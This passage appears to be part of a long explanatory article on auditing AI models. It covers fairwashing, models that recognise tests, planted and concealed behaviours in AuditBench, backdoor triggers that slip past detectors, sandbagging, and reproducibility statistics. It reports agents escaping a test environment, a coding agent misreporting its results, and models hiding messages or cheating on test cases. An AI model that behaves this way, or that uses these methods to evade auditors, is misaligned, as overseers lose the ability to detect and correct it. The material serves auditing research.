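2. The model behaved during the test as it does in use.
3. The tool would have noticed the problem.
4. Someone read the tool's output correctly.

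A clean result looks the same whether or not these hold, so the auditor has to test each one separately.

### A different model for the auditor

A company that could be fined after a bad audit result has a reason to show the auditor something better than its real product, a practice researchers call fairwashing. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that European rules leave room for fairwashing because the platform under audit provides the interface that auditors query.

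Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 30% of women. The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.6, below the auditor's minimum of 0.8. On the interface the auditor queries, the lender substitutes a model that turns enough refusals into approvals that 42% of women are approved, which raises the ratio to 0.84. The auditor measures this ratio correctly but wrongly concludes that the lender meets the standard. Sending ten times as many queries would only make the auditor more confident in that conclusion. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor with no other source of information can't detect the switch if the substitute model meets the standard.

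The control is a second source of answers that the company can't adjust for the auditor, such as the decisions that ordinary users receive. The two sources rarely line up perfectly. For example, users' records may show names but not gender, so the auditor has to infer gender from the name, and wrong guesses produce mismatches even if the company is honest. If the company falsifies a share γ of its answers and the auditor's method of matching records is right with probability p, then

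mismatch rate = γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p)

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used a name-based method with p = 94.2%. With 127 cross-checked answers, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches on average, and more than 12 about 3% of the time. A company that falsified 10% of its answers would produce about 19 on average and exceed 12 about 94% of the time. If it falsified 5%, it would exceed 12 slightly more than half the time. In the researchers' own experiment on a standard dataset of adults' incomes, cross-checking 127 of 750 queries gave a 70% chance of detection.

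The auditor also has to measure p without the company's help. If the company convinced the auditor that the method was right only 85% of the time, the auditor would expect 19 mismatches from an honest company, and falsifying 10% of the answers would look like ordinary noise.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite a case from the 2024 European Parliament elections, in which researchers found significant differences between TikTok's official data interface and what its public interface showed. A bug or a delay could cause such differences as easily as deception could. Whatever the cause, an audit that used only the official interface would not have measured what users saw. Bugs in the auditor's own code can have a similar effect. In Li and colleagues' self-audit, for example, the edited prompts never reached the scorer.

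With a chatbot, the auditor has to compare rates instead of single answers, because even a chatbot that works the same way for auditors and ordinary users can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the auditor in the running case sends 1,000 prompts through the official interface and the same 1,000 from ordinary accounts. If 1% of the answers are harmful in the first set and 4% in the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

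Access to a model's internals can also help auditors catch false reports. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reported a model's answer to a different input. Access to the internals was decisive for catching these false reports, and the layers closest to the input helped most. But extra queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating a fairness gap. The classifiers were much simpler than a language model, and a determined developer might also forge the internals.

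Outside investigators can't always query the model they need to examine. OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved.

A company can also pass an audit honestly and change the model afterwards. Godinot's draft doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, studies fingerprints, sets of queries that an auditor repeats later to see whether the answers have changed. Most published fingerprinting methods did no better than a simple baseline that Godinot introduced. With any fingerprint, a company that knows the queries can keep those answers fixed and change the others, so the auditor needs to keep the queries secret,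 for instance by sending them from ordinary accounts.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better when it detects a test, a clean result shows only how it behaves in tests.

The usual check for evaluation awareness is to have a judge search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute that undermine this check. When the institute asked the models after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. But unprompted mentions of an evaluation fell from 11.0% of cases to 2.3%. An auditor who looked only at unprompted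 remarks would conclude that awareness had dropped by about four fifths.

If a model is asked whether it was being tested and answers correctly, that doesn't show that it noticed during the task, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test. Knowing that the prompt came from a benchmark doesn't show this either, because the model may have treated it as an ordinary request.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to get around this by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol "§" to its answer as a signal whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared, using ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into words, and activation oracles. None of these tools predicted it reliably.

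However, the symbol is an imperfect label for whether the model recognises an evaluation, which may make the tools look worse than they are. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge quiz, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 14.8% of real conversations. It probably misses some cases where the model recognises an evaluation, since the model without the extra training mentioned one on 14.0% of the HarmBench requests. The symbol may partly mark questions that look like a quiz.

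Studies also disagree on how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another study they cite, such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

An auditor can test the premise by running the same tasks with and without signs of an evaluation. The signs might be an obviously invented company, a quiz-like format or a statement about who is reading the answers. If the chatbot in the running case gave harmful answers 1% of the time with the signs and 4% without them, the 1% would be a poor estimate of its behaviour in use. If both rates were 1%, the auditor would be somewhat reassured, but the model might have recognised both versions as tests. Basing the tasks on transcripts of real use reduces that risk.

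### What 300 clean runs rule out

A test that reaches the right model in its normal state can still miss a rare behaviour. Suppose an auditor runs 300 conversations and finds nothing. If the behaviour occurs in a share f of conversations and the tool has a sensitivity of s, then

chance of missing it entirely = (1 − f × s)³⁰⁰

| How often the behaviour occurs | Perfect tool | Tool with 60% sensitivity |
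|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 conversations | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 16% |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | 41% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 84% |

The rule of 3/n from the discussion of clean controls applies here too. With a perfect tool, 300 clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on how often the behaviour occurs. If the tool detects the behaviour only 60% of the time, the bound is about 1.7%. A behaviour that occurs once in 200 conversations would occur about 5,000 times in a million conversations, but 300 runs with the 60% tool would miss it about two times in five. To have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, an auditor with this tool would need about 5,000 runs.

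These figures hold only if the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are 20 prompts repeated 15 times each, and the behaviour depends mainly on the prompt, the auditor has effectively tested closer to 20 cases. The upper bound for a perfect tool is then about 14% instead of 1%.

They also assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. Some behaviours appear only under a specific condition, such as a particular word in the prompt or a user from a particular company. If none of the test prompts meets the condition, f is zero in the test, and the auditor won't find the behaviour however many conversations they run.

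The tool's sensitivity is also uncertain. An auditor usually estimates it with planted controls. If a tool finds 18 of 30 planted cases, its estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 77%. The chance of missing a 1-in-200 behaviour in 300 runs could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 54%. Sensitivity also varies between problems and may be close to zero in a blind spot, as with some activation oracles trained on the finished model.

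### AuditBench

AuditBench (Sheshadri et al., February 2026) uses planted controls to test whole audits. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each playing a fictional chatbot with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user or self-promotion, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when the context suggests that it is generating training data.

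The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour as if researchers had discovered it in the chatbot. Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which made them too easy to audit, so the researchers trained each one to stop admitting it, using either a milder or a stronger method. The milder method used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods for each of 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

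The auditor was a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 classifier counted the audit as a success if any guess captured the behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set.

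| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (default agent) | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as a chatbot. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the target's answer. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives the results of running them all. Petri, the tool described at the start, supplied the 50 most suspicious conversations from about 318 with each target. Honesty steering shifts the target's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest.

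How the researchers had trained the target mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, and in 22.2% of audits of models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On the latter models, which were the hardest, 9 of the 12 extra tools lowered the success rate compared with no extra tool, and the best one raised it by only 2.1 percentage points.

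The result on the hardest models is weaker evidence that the tools do harm than it may appear. Each tool had 224 audits on these models, so chance could easily produce a difference of three or four points between two equally good sets of tools. All 12 comparisons also use the same result for the default agent, so if chance raised that result, most of the tools would look worse at once. The data still show no sign that any tool helped much on these models.

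Averages also hide large differences between behaviours. The agent with the Petri transcripts found the habit of deferring to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for the default agent. But it found the model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for the default agent. A benchmark with a different mix of behaviours could have ranked Petri above the default agent.

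Tools that read a model's internals had mixed results. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The default agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits, and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which highlighted features related to regulation and criticism of government. However, this was one of 12 models that the researchers had used to tune their tools, so the gain might be smaller on a new model. With an activation oracle, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits.

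Sheshadri and colleagues do not report how often ten guesses match the planted behaviour by luck, or how often they would match if the agent audited the original Llama model. The 35.5% is therefore not a pure detection rate. Suppose luck alone produced a match 15% of the time. The real detection rate d would satisfy

0.355 = d + (1 − d) × 0.15

which gives 24%. On the hardest models, the average of 22.2% would shrink to about 8%. The true effect of luck surely varies from one behaviour to another. Comparisons between tools are probably safer than the absolute figures, though a tool that encourages more varied guesses would also get more lucky matches.

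The agent's instructions also include the fact that the target has a planted behaviour. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find and may stop early. AuditBench measures how often an agent can identify a problem after being told that one exists, so it can't measure how often the same agent would wrongly declare a model clean.

### Why useful tools didn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence but doesn't improve the audit. They offer three explanations.

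Agents never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed some behaviours in the models that had learned from documents, but agents with the plain version found the same behaviours only about 15% of the time. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway, instead of one that might lead it to reveal something. Scaffolding helped because it took these choices away from the agent.

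Some tools distracted agents from methods that worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, which default agents almost never raised. Honesty steering caused a similar problem by often making targets admit to faults they didn't have. On the models that had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

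In other cases, the agent had the evidence but misread it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder gave a good clue by pointing to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check for this kind of cheating. Another target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents reported it as flattery.

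An auditor can misread a tool's output and wrongly report a clean result even when the tool has worked, so the reading needs its own control. Sheshadri and colleagues used two tests that could provide one. In the first, a model that had been told the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output would help an uninformed auditor find it. In the second, a model that had not been told received all the output at once and made ten guesses. If the first model rates the evidence as strong but the second still guesses wrong, the fault is probably in the reading. However, the first model may overrate the evidence, because a clue is easier to recognise once the answer is known.

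An auditor can run a simpler version during a real audit. Suppose someone adds 20 transcripts that clearly show a problem to a set of 500, without telling the reader which ones they are. If the reader reports 12 of the 20, the reading step has a sensitivity of about 60%. If the tool that supplies the transcripts also catches 60% of real cases, the two together catch only 36%. The chance of missing a 1-in-200 behaviour in 300 runs then rises to 58%.

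### When a planted control is valid

When a tool fails to find a planted behaviour, the tool has made an error only if the model actually has that behaviour. Suppose an auditor tries to train a behaviour into 20 models and the tool finds it in 12, for an apparent sensitivity of 60%. If the training had no effect on five of the models, and all 12 detections are among the other 15, the tool's true sensitivity is 80%. The auditor therefore has to confirm that each behaviour is present, using a method other than the tool under test.

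The behaviour should also be absent, or at least much rarer, in the model before planting. Otherwise the tool may be finding something the original model already did, and the auditor can't tell whether the training added anything.

AuditBench checks both conditions. For every model, the researchers generated 50 scenarios designed to bring out the planted behaviour and had a classifier score the responses. They ran the same test on the original Llama model as a baseline. All 56 altered models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original did. This shows that the training had an effect, though the original may sometimes have behaved the same way.

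Liu and Zou (2026) made a similar check in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* before testing a backdoor detector. They altered models that sort text into categories so that a hidden trigger forces the answer an attacker wants. For example, putting the nonsense word "cf" in the middle of a scathing film review makes the model label the review positive. The models gave the attacker's label on at least 98.7% of inputs containing the trigger. Their accuracy on ordinary inputs was between 84.0% and 96.8%, so an auditor who used only those inputs would have found a working classifier.

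Liu and Zou give no comparable figure for models without the backdoor, so their check shows that the behaviour was present but not that it was absent beforehand. This matters little here, because a nonsense word is unlikely to turn nearly every negative review positive without a backdoor. It would matter more for a subtle behaviour such as flattery, which many chatbots already show to some degree.

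A planted model should also have no other peculiarity that gives it away. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts of their own models for unplanned behaviours and found that in 20.3% of them, the target went on after its answer to write a fake reply from the user. All but five of these 2,240 transcripts came from models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was an error in the data for that training method, where about 11% of the training pairs gave a user's message as the example to imitate instead of the chatbot's answer.

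A tool could have used the fake replies to recognise an altered model without detecting the planted behaviour. The replies could also have distracted the agent and made these models seem harder to audit than they were. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the rate of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. Spot checks of three retrained models found smaller side effects, such as invented facts and off-topic remarks.

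A clean control model, trained the same way but without the planted behaviour, would show whether a tool is responding only to the training.

### Traces left by the planting

Even a valid planted behaviour can make a tool seem better at finding natural problems than it is. Researchers usually plant a behaviour through short, narrow training, which can leave traces that ordinary training would not. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this concern about their own models, citing earlier work in which simple tools identified the subject of such training by comparing a model's activations before and after it.

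The results for text completion suggest the concern is justified. The scaffolded version succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model recently trained on 40,000 documents about its own odd behaviour is likely to write something similar when asked to continue a document. A real model with a hidden fault would probably not have learned the fault from thousands of accurate descriptions of it.

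One of the most successful audits used a similar trace. A target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The default agent rarely found this. With scaffolded user sampling, the target wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the target treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. But the clue came from the training examples, so a model that had developed the same favouritism in another way might not have produced those users.

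Planted behaviours can be harder to find in other respects. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained their models to hide the behaviour, while many natural faults show up openly in ordinary conversations. Testing a tool on a planted behaviour therefore measures its sensitivity to problems that arose and were concealed in a particular way, which is not necessarily an upper bound on its sensitivity to other problems, so it helps to plant the same behaviour by several methods.

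Tests can also overstate how well a tool would cope with an attacker if the planted behaviours aren't designed to evade it. Liu and Zou's detector checks whether the short explanation that accompanies a classifier's label is grounded in the input text. On a news-sorting task, between 1% and 50% of attacks on a Qwen model got past the detector, depending on the type of trigger, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. When Liu and Zou trained the backdoored models to give explanations that looked well grounded, between 69% and 92% of attacks got past it, even with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

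### Auditing games

In exercises known as auditing games, one group plants a behaviour in a model and other groups try to work out what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), three of four teams discovered that the model had a hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues report that the fourth team, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

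*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough. Sandbagging makes a clean result especially hard to trust, because an auditor looking for a dangerous ability may take a poor score as evidence that the model lacks it.

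Both results seem to conflict with AuditBench, where the three best tools didn't use the model's internals. This may be partly because those tools still need unusual access. Text completion and user sampling bypass the normal chat format, and a company's public interface may not allow that. The human teams may also have made better use of internals and training data than an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could. Four teams in one game are too few to separate these explanations, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

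## Reproducibility checks

Auditors can repeat most audits, unlike an auditing game, and what a repeat can reveal depends on who does it and with which tools. In a rerun, the same team runs the same code with the same settings. In a reproduction, another team repeats the audit from the materials that the first team released. In a replication, a new team asks the same question with its own tools. (Researchers use these names inconsistently.)

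| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Random variation, server faults, steps that depend on the time or the machine | Any bug that behaves the same way every time |
| Reproduction | Missing instructions, undocumented manual fixes, conflicts between the code and its description | Unnoticed bugs in the released code, flaws in the method |
| Replication | Bugs and choices specific to the first team's tools | Errors that both teams share |

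### Bugs that reproduce perfectly

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, a study of how well AI coding agents reproduce machine-learning experiments, write a measurement as

Y = μ + D + ε

Departures from the specification and random variation can both shift an audit's result away from the average result of running the experiment exactly as specified. When a team reruns its own audit, the random variation differs each time, so averaging several runs reduces the random error. But the team also repeats any departure it made the first time, so averaging doesn't remove the shift that departure caused. A second team that works from the written description may expose this shift, because it is unlikely to make the same departure. Even a perfect reproduction repeats any flaw in the specification itself.

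In the running case, the specification includes the judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, so the auditor's reruns and another team's reproduction will all give roughly 5.85%. To get close to the true rate of 1%, a team would probably have to use a better judge, correct for the judge's errors or read the answers itself.

A deterministic bug produces the same error on every run, and that consistency can look like strong confirmation. The faulty ToxiGen scorer described earlier would have given the same ratio of 20 however often the researchers ran it. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports another case. A review of the study's own code found eight issues, the most consequential being that the pipeline cut prompts short. Rerunning the old version would have cut the same prompts in the same places. The team fixed the code and ran the whole study again.

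A replication can catch such bugs, but if the two teams' results differ, someone still has to work out why. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it and Anthropic had each run their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models. A coding error in one company's tools probably wouldn't appear in the other's. However, separately designed evaluations tend to measure slightly different things, so different results don't necessarily mean that either company made a mistake.

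### What to fix and record

Anyone who repeats an audit needs to know what the first team ran.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Target model | Exact version, provider and numerical precision |
| Sampling | Temperature, token limit, random seeds and number of runs |
| Prompts | The full text the model received, including system instructions and examples |
| Test items | Which items the audit used, and in what order |
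| Judge | Version, instructions, sampling settings and threshold |
| Harness | Version of the software that runs the test, extracts the answers and scores them |
| Failed runs | Every crash, timeout and unreadable answer, and the reason for any rerun |

Numerical precision is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues compared models stored at 16 bits per weight with compressed 4-bit versions. The typical difference in score was 1.7 percentage points, but the largest was 20.7.

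Failed runs matter because they are rarely a random sample. Suppose 30 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are harmful, and 50 long answers time out, including 20 of the harmful ones. If the auditor drops the timeouts, the harmful rate falls from 3% to 1.1% (10 of 950). A second team with a faster connection would get a different rate and could not explain the gap. Reruns need rules too, because an auditor who repeats only the surprising results will end up with fewer of them. Wang and colleagues told the people who produced their reference scores not to discard a valid run just because it disagreed with the published number.

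Published papers often omit details needed to reproduce their results. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on multi-step systems, such as agents that use tools. It reports that 75% lacked randomness controls (seeds, sampling strategy and number of runs) and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps. Between 42% and 59% of papers, depending on the type of system, fully specified the judge settings.

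Pattnayak and Bhatia then tried to reconstruct the evaluations in 20 of the papers from the text and appendices alone, and report that they succeeded twice. Their table suggests that two is too high, because a reconstruction counted only if every essential component was fully specified, and the table lists no paper with a full generation prompt or full sampling settings. The result shows only how little the papers themselves contain. More of the evaluations may be repeatable, because the researchers deliberately ignored code repositories, where many teams publish such details.

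### Hosted models and judges that change

Even a complete record may not be enough to reproduce an audit if the target model or the judge runs on a company's servers. The company can update the model without changing its name, and a later run with identical settings then uses a different model. If the result differs, the auditor can't tell whether the first audit was wrong or the model has changed.

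Updating the judge can create a false trend. Suppose the specificity of the judge in the running case rises from 95% to 97%. The reported rate drops from 5.85% to 3.87%, so the chatbot seems to give a third fewer harmful answers, although it hasn't changed.

An auditor who saved the original answers can check whether the judge has changed by having the current judge score them again. If the old answers now also score 3.87%, the judge has changed. Even an unchanged judge may label a few answers differently from one run to the next, so the auditor should measure that variation before attributing a small shift to an update.

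Where possible, auditors should use dated model versions, which providers promise not to change, or a judge model with downloadable weights. Once a provider withdraws a dated version, auditors can still recheck the scoring of saved answers, but they can no longer ask that version new questions.

### Rankings that depend on the configuration

In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues examined how much the choice among reasonable settings can change a comparison between models. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on the five benchmarks from their self-audit. They varied the prompt template, the sampling settings, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether the score came from the model's written answer or from the probabilities it gave to the options. This produced 48 configurations per benchmark, except for CrowS-Pairs, which had 12 because it can be scored only by probabilities.

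The flip rate for a pair of models is the share of configurations in which the model that leads less often is ahead, so it can't exceed 50%. If one model leads in 30 configurations and the other in 18, the flip rate is 18 ÷ 48, or 37.5%. The table gives the highest flip rate for any pair and the number of different rankings of the three models that appeared.

| Benchmark | Rankings reached, out of 6 | Flip rate, all configurations | Written answers only | Probabilities only |
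|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 5 | 48% | 36% | 0% |
| BBQ | 4 | 44% | 25% | 8% |
| ToxiGen | 5 | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| XSTest | 6 | 29% | 36% | 17% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 | 25% | – | 25% |

On XSTest, someone could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the right configuration. Five of the six were still possible without the most random sampling setting.

The flip rate counts a lead of any size, so a high rate may mean that the models are too close to rank, not that the settings have large effects. If two models were equally good, tiny changes could put each of them ahead in about half the configurations. Either way, a claim that "model A is safer than model B" would be unreliable if it were based on one configuration, though a wide gap between two models should be harder to reverse. All three models tested are small.

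Naming the benchmark and the usual settings is not enough to identify a test. Li and colleagues ran Qwen through three popular evaluation packages (lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect) with the same nominal settings. The scores spanned 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Each package drew its own sample of 300 questions, and the scoring methods differed. For example, one package compared the probabilities of the full answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. The study can't separate the effects of these differences, but a team that reported only "TruthfulQA, no examples, temperature zero" would leave all of them unspecified.

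### Reproduction from released materials

*ReproBridge* reports how often other people could reproduce machine-learning results from a team's published materials. Wang and colleagues selected 1,463 results from 36 papers with public code. Five people separately tried to reproduce each result, with help from coding agents. Their scores agreed with the published number for 1,029 results (70.3%) and disagreed for 183 (12.5%). Missing files, faulty code or similar obstacles blocked another 186, and 65 required too much computing power or restricted access.

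To decide whether two numbers agree, Wang and colleagues use the spread of the five scores. If their average is x̄ and their standard deviation is s, a new result should fall within

x̄ ± 2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5)

about 95% of the time, assuming roughly normal variation. (They widen the range to 1% of the average if it would otherwise be narrower.) Scores of 69, 69.5, 70, 70.5 and 71 have an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 0.79, so the range is 67.6 to 72.4. A published score of 68 would agree with them, even though it is lower than all five.

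Four AI models tried to reproduce the 1,029 results that people had already reproduced. On average, they succeeded 76.4% of the time with the released code and 92.6% with an improved package containing repaired code, installation instructions, launch scripts and a written guide. Many of the failures with the released code therefore came from missing information, not from errors in the original results. One paper, for example, didn't specify how to combine four distances. An agent added them and reported 60, but it should have averaged them to get 15.

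A failed reproduction is weak evidence against an audit until someone has looked for the cause. A successful one can still be wrong, because a package that makes an audit easy to repeat also preserves its mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their packages can preserve wrong choices or introduce new ones. When a paper conflicted with its code, as often happened, they followed the paper. In a separate analysis, the researchers and AI agents recorded 238 such contradictions, including a learning rate that was ten times higher in the code than in the paper.

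### Changing the auditor

*ReproBridge* didn't count a matching number as a success if the agent had cheated. One agent measured a duration of 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, a projection for the full dataset. An AI auditor therefore checked the code and logs for copied values, altered outputs and substituted calculations. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex as the main auditor and repeated the inspection with Anthropic's Claude to see whether the choice of auditor affected their conclusions.

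The table shows how many matching results each auditor invalidated when the agents had used the released code. It also shows how many percentage points the improved package raised the success rate.

| Agent's model | Invalidated by Codex | Invalidated by Claude | Improvement, Codex | Improvement, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63 of 805 | 41 of 805 | 19.7 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51 of 838 | 4 of 838 | 17.0 | 12.4 |
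| Claude Opus 5 | 43 of 961 | 0 of 961 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 173 of 869 | 119 of 869 | 22.9 | 18.0 |

On the same 838 results from Sonnet 5, Codex invalidated 51 and Claude only 4. The improved package still did better for every model under both auditors, so the direction of the main comparison doesn't depend on the auditor. The size of the improvement does depend on it, and for Opus 5 it is less than half as large with Claude as the auditor as with Codex.

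Two people checked 818 outcomes from eight randomly chosen papers, including outcomes that neither auditor had flagged, because agreement on the direction can't show which auditor was more accurate. They judged 39 to be invalid. Codex had caught 31 of these (79.5%) and Claude 24 (61.5%), and each had wrongly flagged 4 of the 779 valid outcomes. In this sample, then, Codex flagged more outcomes because it caught more real violations. Both detection rates are rough, since the auditors differed by only seven cases and results from the same paper can share evidence.

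Both auditors missed some violations, so the reported success rates are slightly too high. Of the 39 invalid outcomes, 33 came from the released code and 6 from the improved packages. Missed violations therefore probably inflate the released code's success rate more, and the true improvement may be somewhat larger than either auditor's figures show.

### Paired comparisons

Repeated scores are rarely identical, so an auditor has to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly before an update and 136 after it, so its score drops from 0.70 to 0.68. Seven answers that were right are now wrong, and three that were wrong are now right.

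If the auditor treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200) = 0.046

But both scores come from the same 200 questions, and hard questions tend to stay hard. A paired comparison uses the change on each question: −1 for the seven that became wrong, +1 for the three that became right, and 0 for the rest. The variance of these changes is 10/200 − (4/200)² = 0.0496, so the standard error is

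√(0.0496 ÷ 200) = 0.016

The paired 95% interval runs from a drop of about 5 points to a gain of about 1, while the unpaired one runs from a drop of 11 to a gain of 7. Neither shows a clear change. But with 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the drop would be four standard errors in the paired comparison and only 1.4 in the unpaired one, so an auditor who ignored the pairing would miss a real decline.

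Pairing helps less when many answers change. If 34 answers had become wrong and 30 right, nearly a third of the results would have changed. The score would still have dropped from 0.70 to 0.68, but the paired standard error would be 0.040. An auditor should therefore report how many results changed as well as the two scores.

### How many reruns are enough

Audit results can vary a lot between runs when a model plays the user or judges the answers. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports this variation for SimpleAudit, a tool that scores a model's safety from 0 to 100. The researchers ran each audit ten times and compared the average of fewer runs with the average of all ten. For safe models, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. The researchers concluded that ten runs make the scores stable to within about one point.

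That conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs are also part of the ten. Leaving out one run moves the average by a ninth of the distance between that run and the ten-run average, so a gap of 8.3 always shrinks to 0.9, however variable the tool is. If the runs are independent and roughly normal, a ten-run average for a safe model would typically be about 2.8 points from its long-run value. A difference of 5 points between two such models would be about one standard error, so ten runs would not be enough to establish it, although a difference of 20 points would still be clear.

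### Peeking and stopping early

The usual formulas for standard errors and p-values assume that the auditor decided in advance how much data to collect. An auditor may instead check the results along the way and stop when they look conclusive. Each check is another opportunity for a striking result to appear by chance, and stopping prevents later data from correcting it. With a standard test at the 5% level, checking ten times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false finding to about 19%, and checking 100 times raises it to about 37%. Stopping as soon as the results look clean makes the auditor more likely to miss a real problem.

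Anytime-valid methods allow an auditor to check after every answer and stop at any point. One version works like a series of bets against the developer's claim. Suppose the developer claims that at most 2% of answers are harmful, and the auditor suspects 4%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each answer:

- by 0.04 ÷ 0.02 = 2 if the answer is harmful
- by 0.96 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.98 if it is harmless

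If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 ÷ 0.98) = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If the true rate is lower, the auditor should expect to lose. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the audit lasts. An auditor who rejects the claim when the stake reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. For example, 16 harmful answers out of 400 would bring the stake to about 24, which is enough to reject the claim.

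This freedom can require a larger sample. If the true rate is 4%, an ordinary test with a fixed sample needs about 390 answers to have an 80% chance of rejecting the claim, while the betting test needs roughly 600. But the betting test can stop much sooner if the problem is worse than expected. At a true rate of 8%, it would need only about 90 answers on average.

*Adaptive Auditing of AI Systems with Anytime-Valid Guarantees* (2026) applies this kind of guarantee to AI audits, where the auditor often chooses the next test based on earlier results. The test above is valid for such choices only if the 2% claim applies to every prompt the auditor might choose. If the claim is about an average over ordinary requests and the auditor moves towards the most dangerous ones, the stake can grow even though the claim is true.

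Like an ordinary hypothesis test, the betting test accounts only for chance, not for the judge's errors. If it used the judge's labels in the running example, it would reject the developer's claim after about 150 answers, even though the claim is true.

### Audit cards and Anthropic's recommendations
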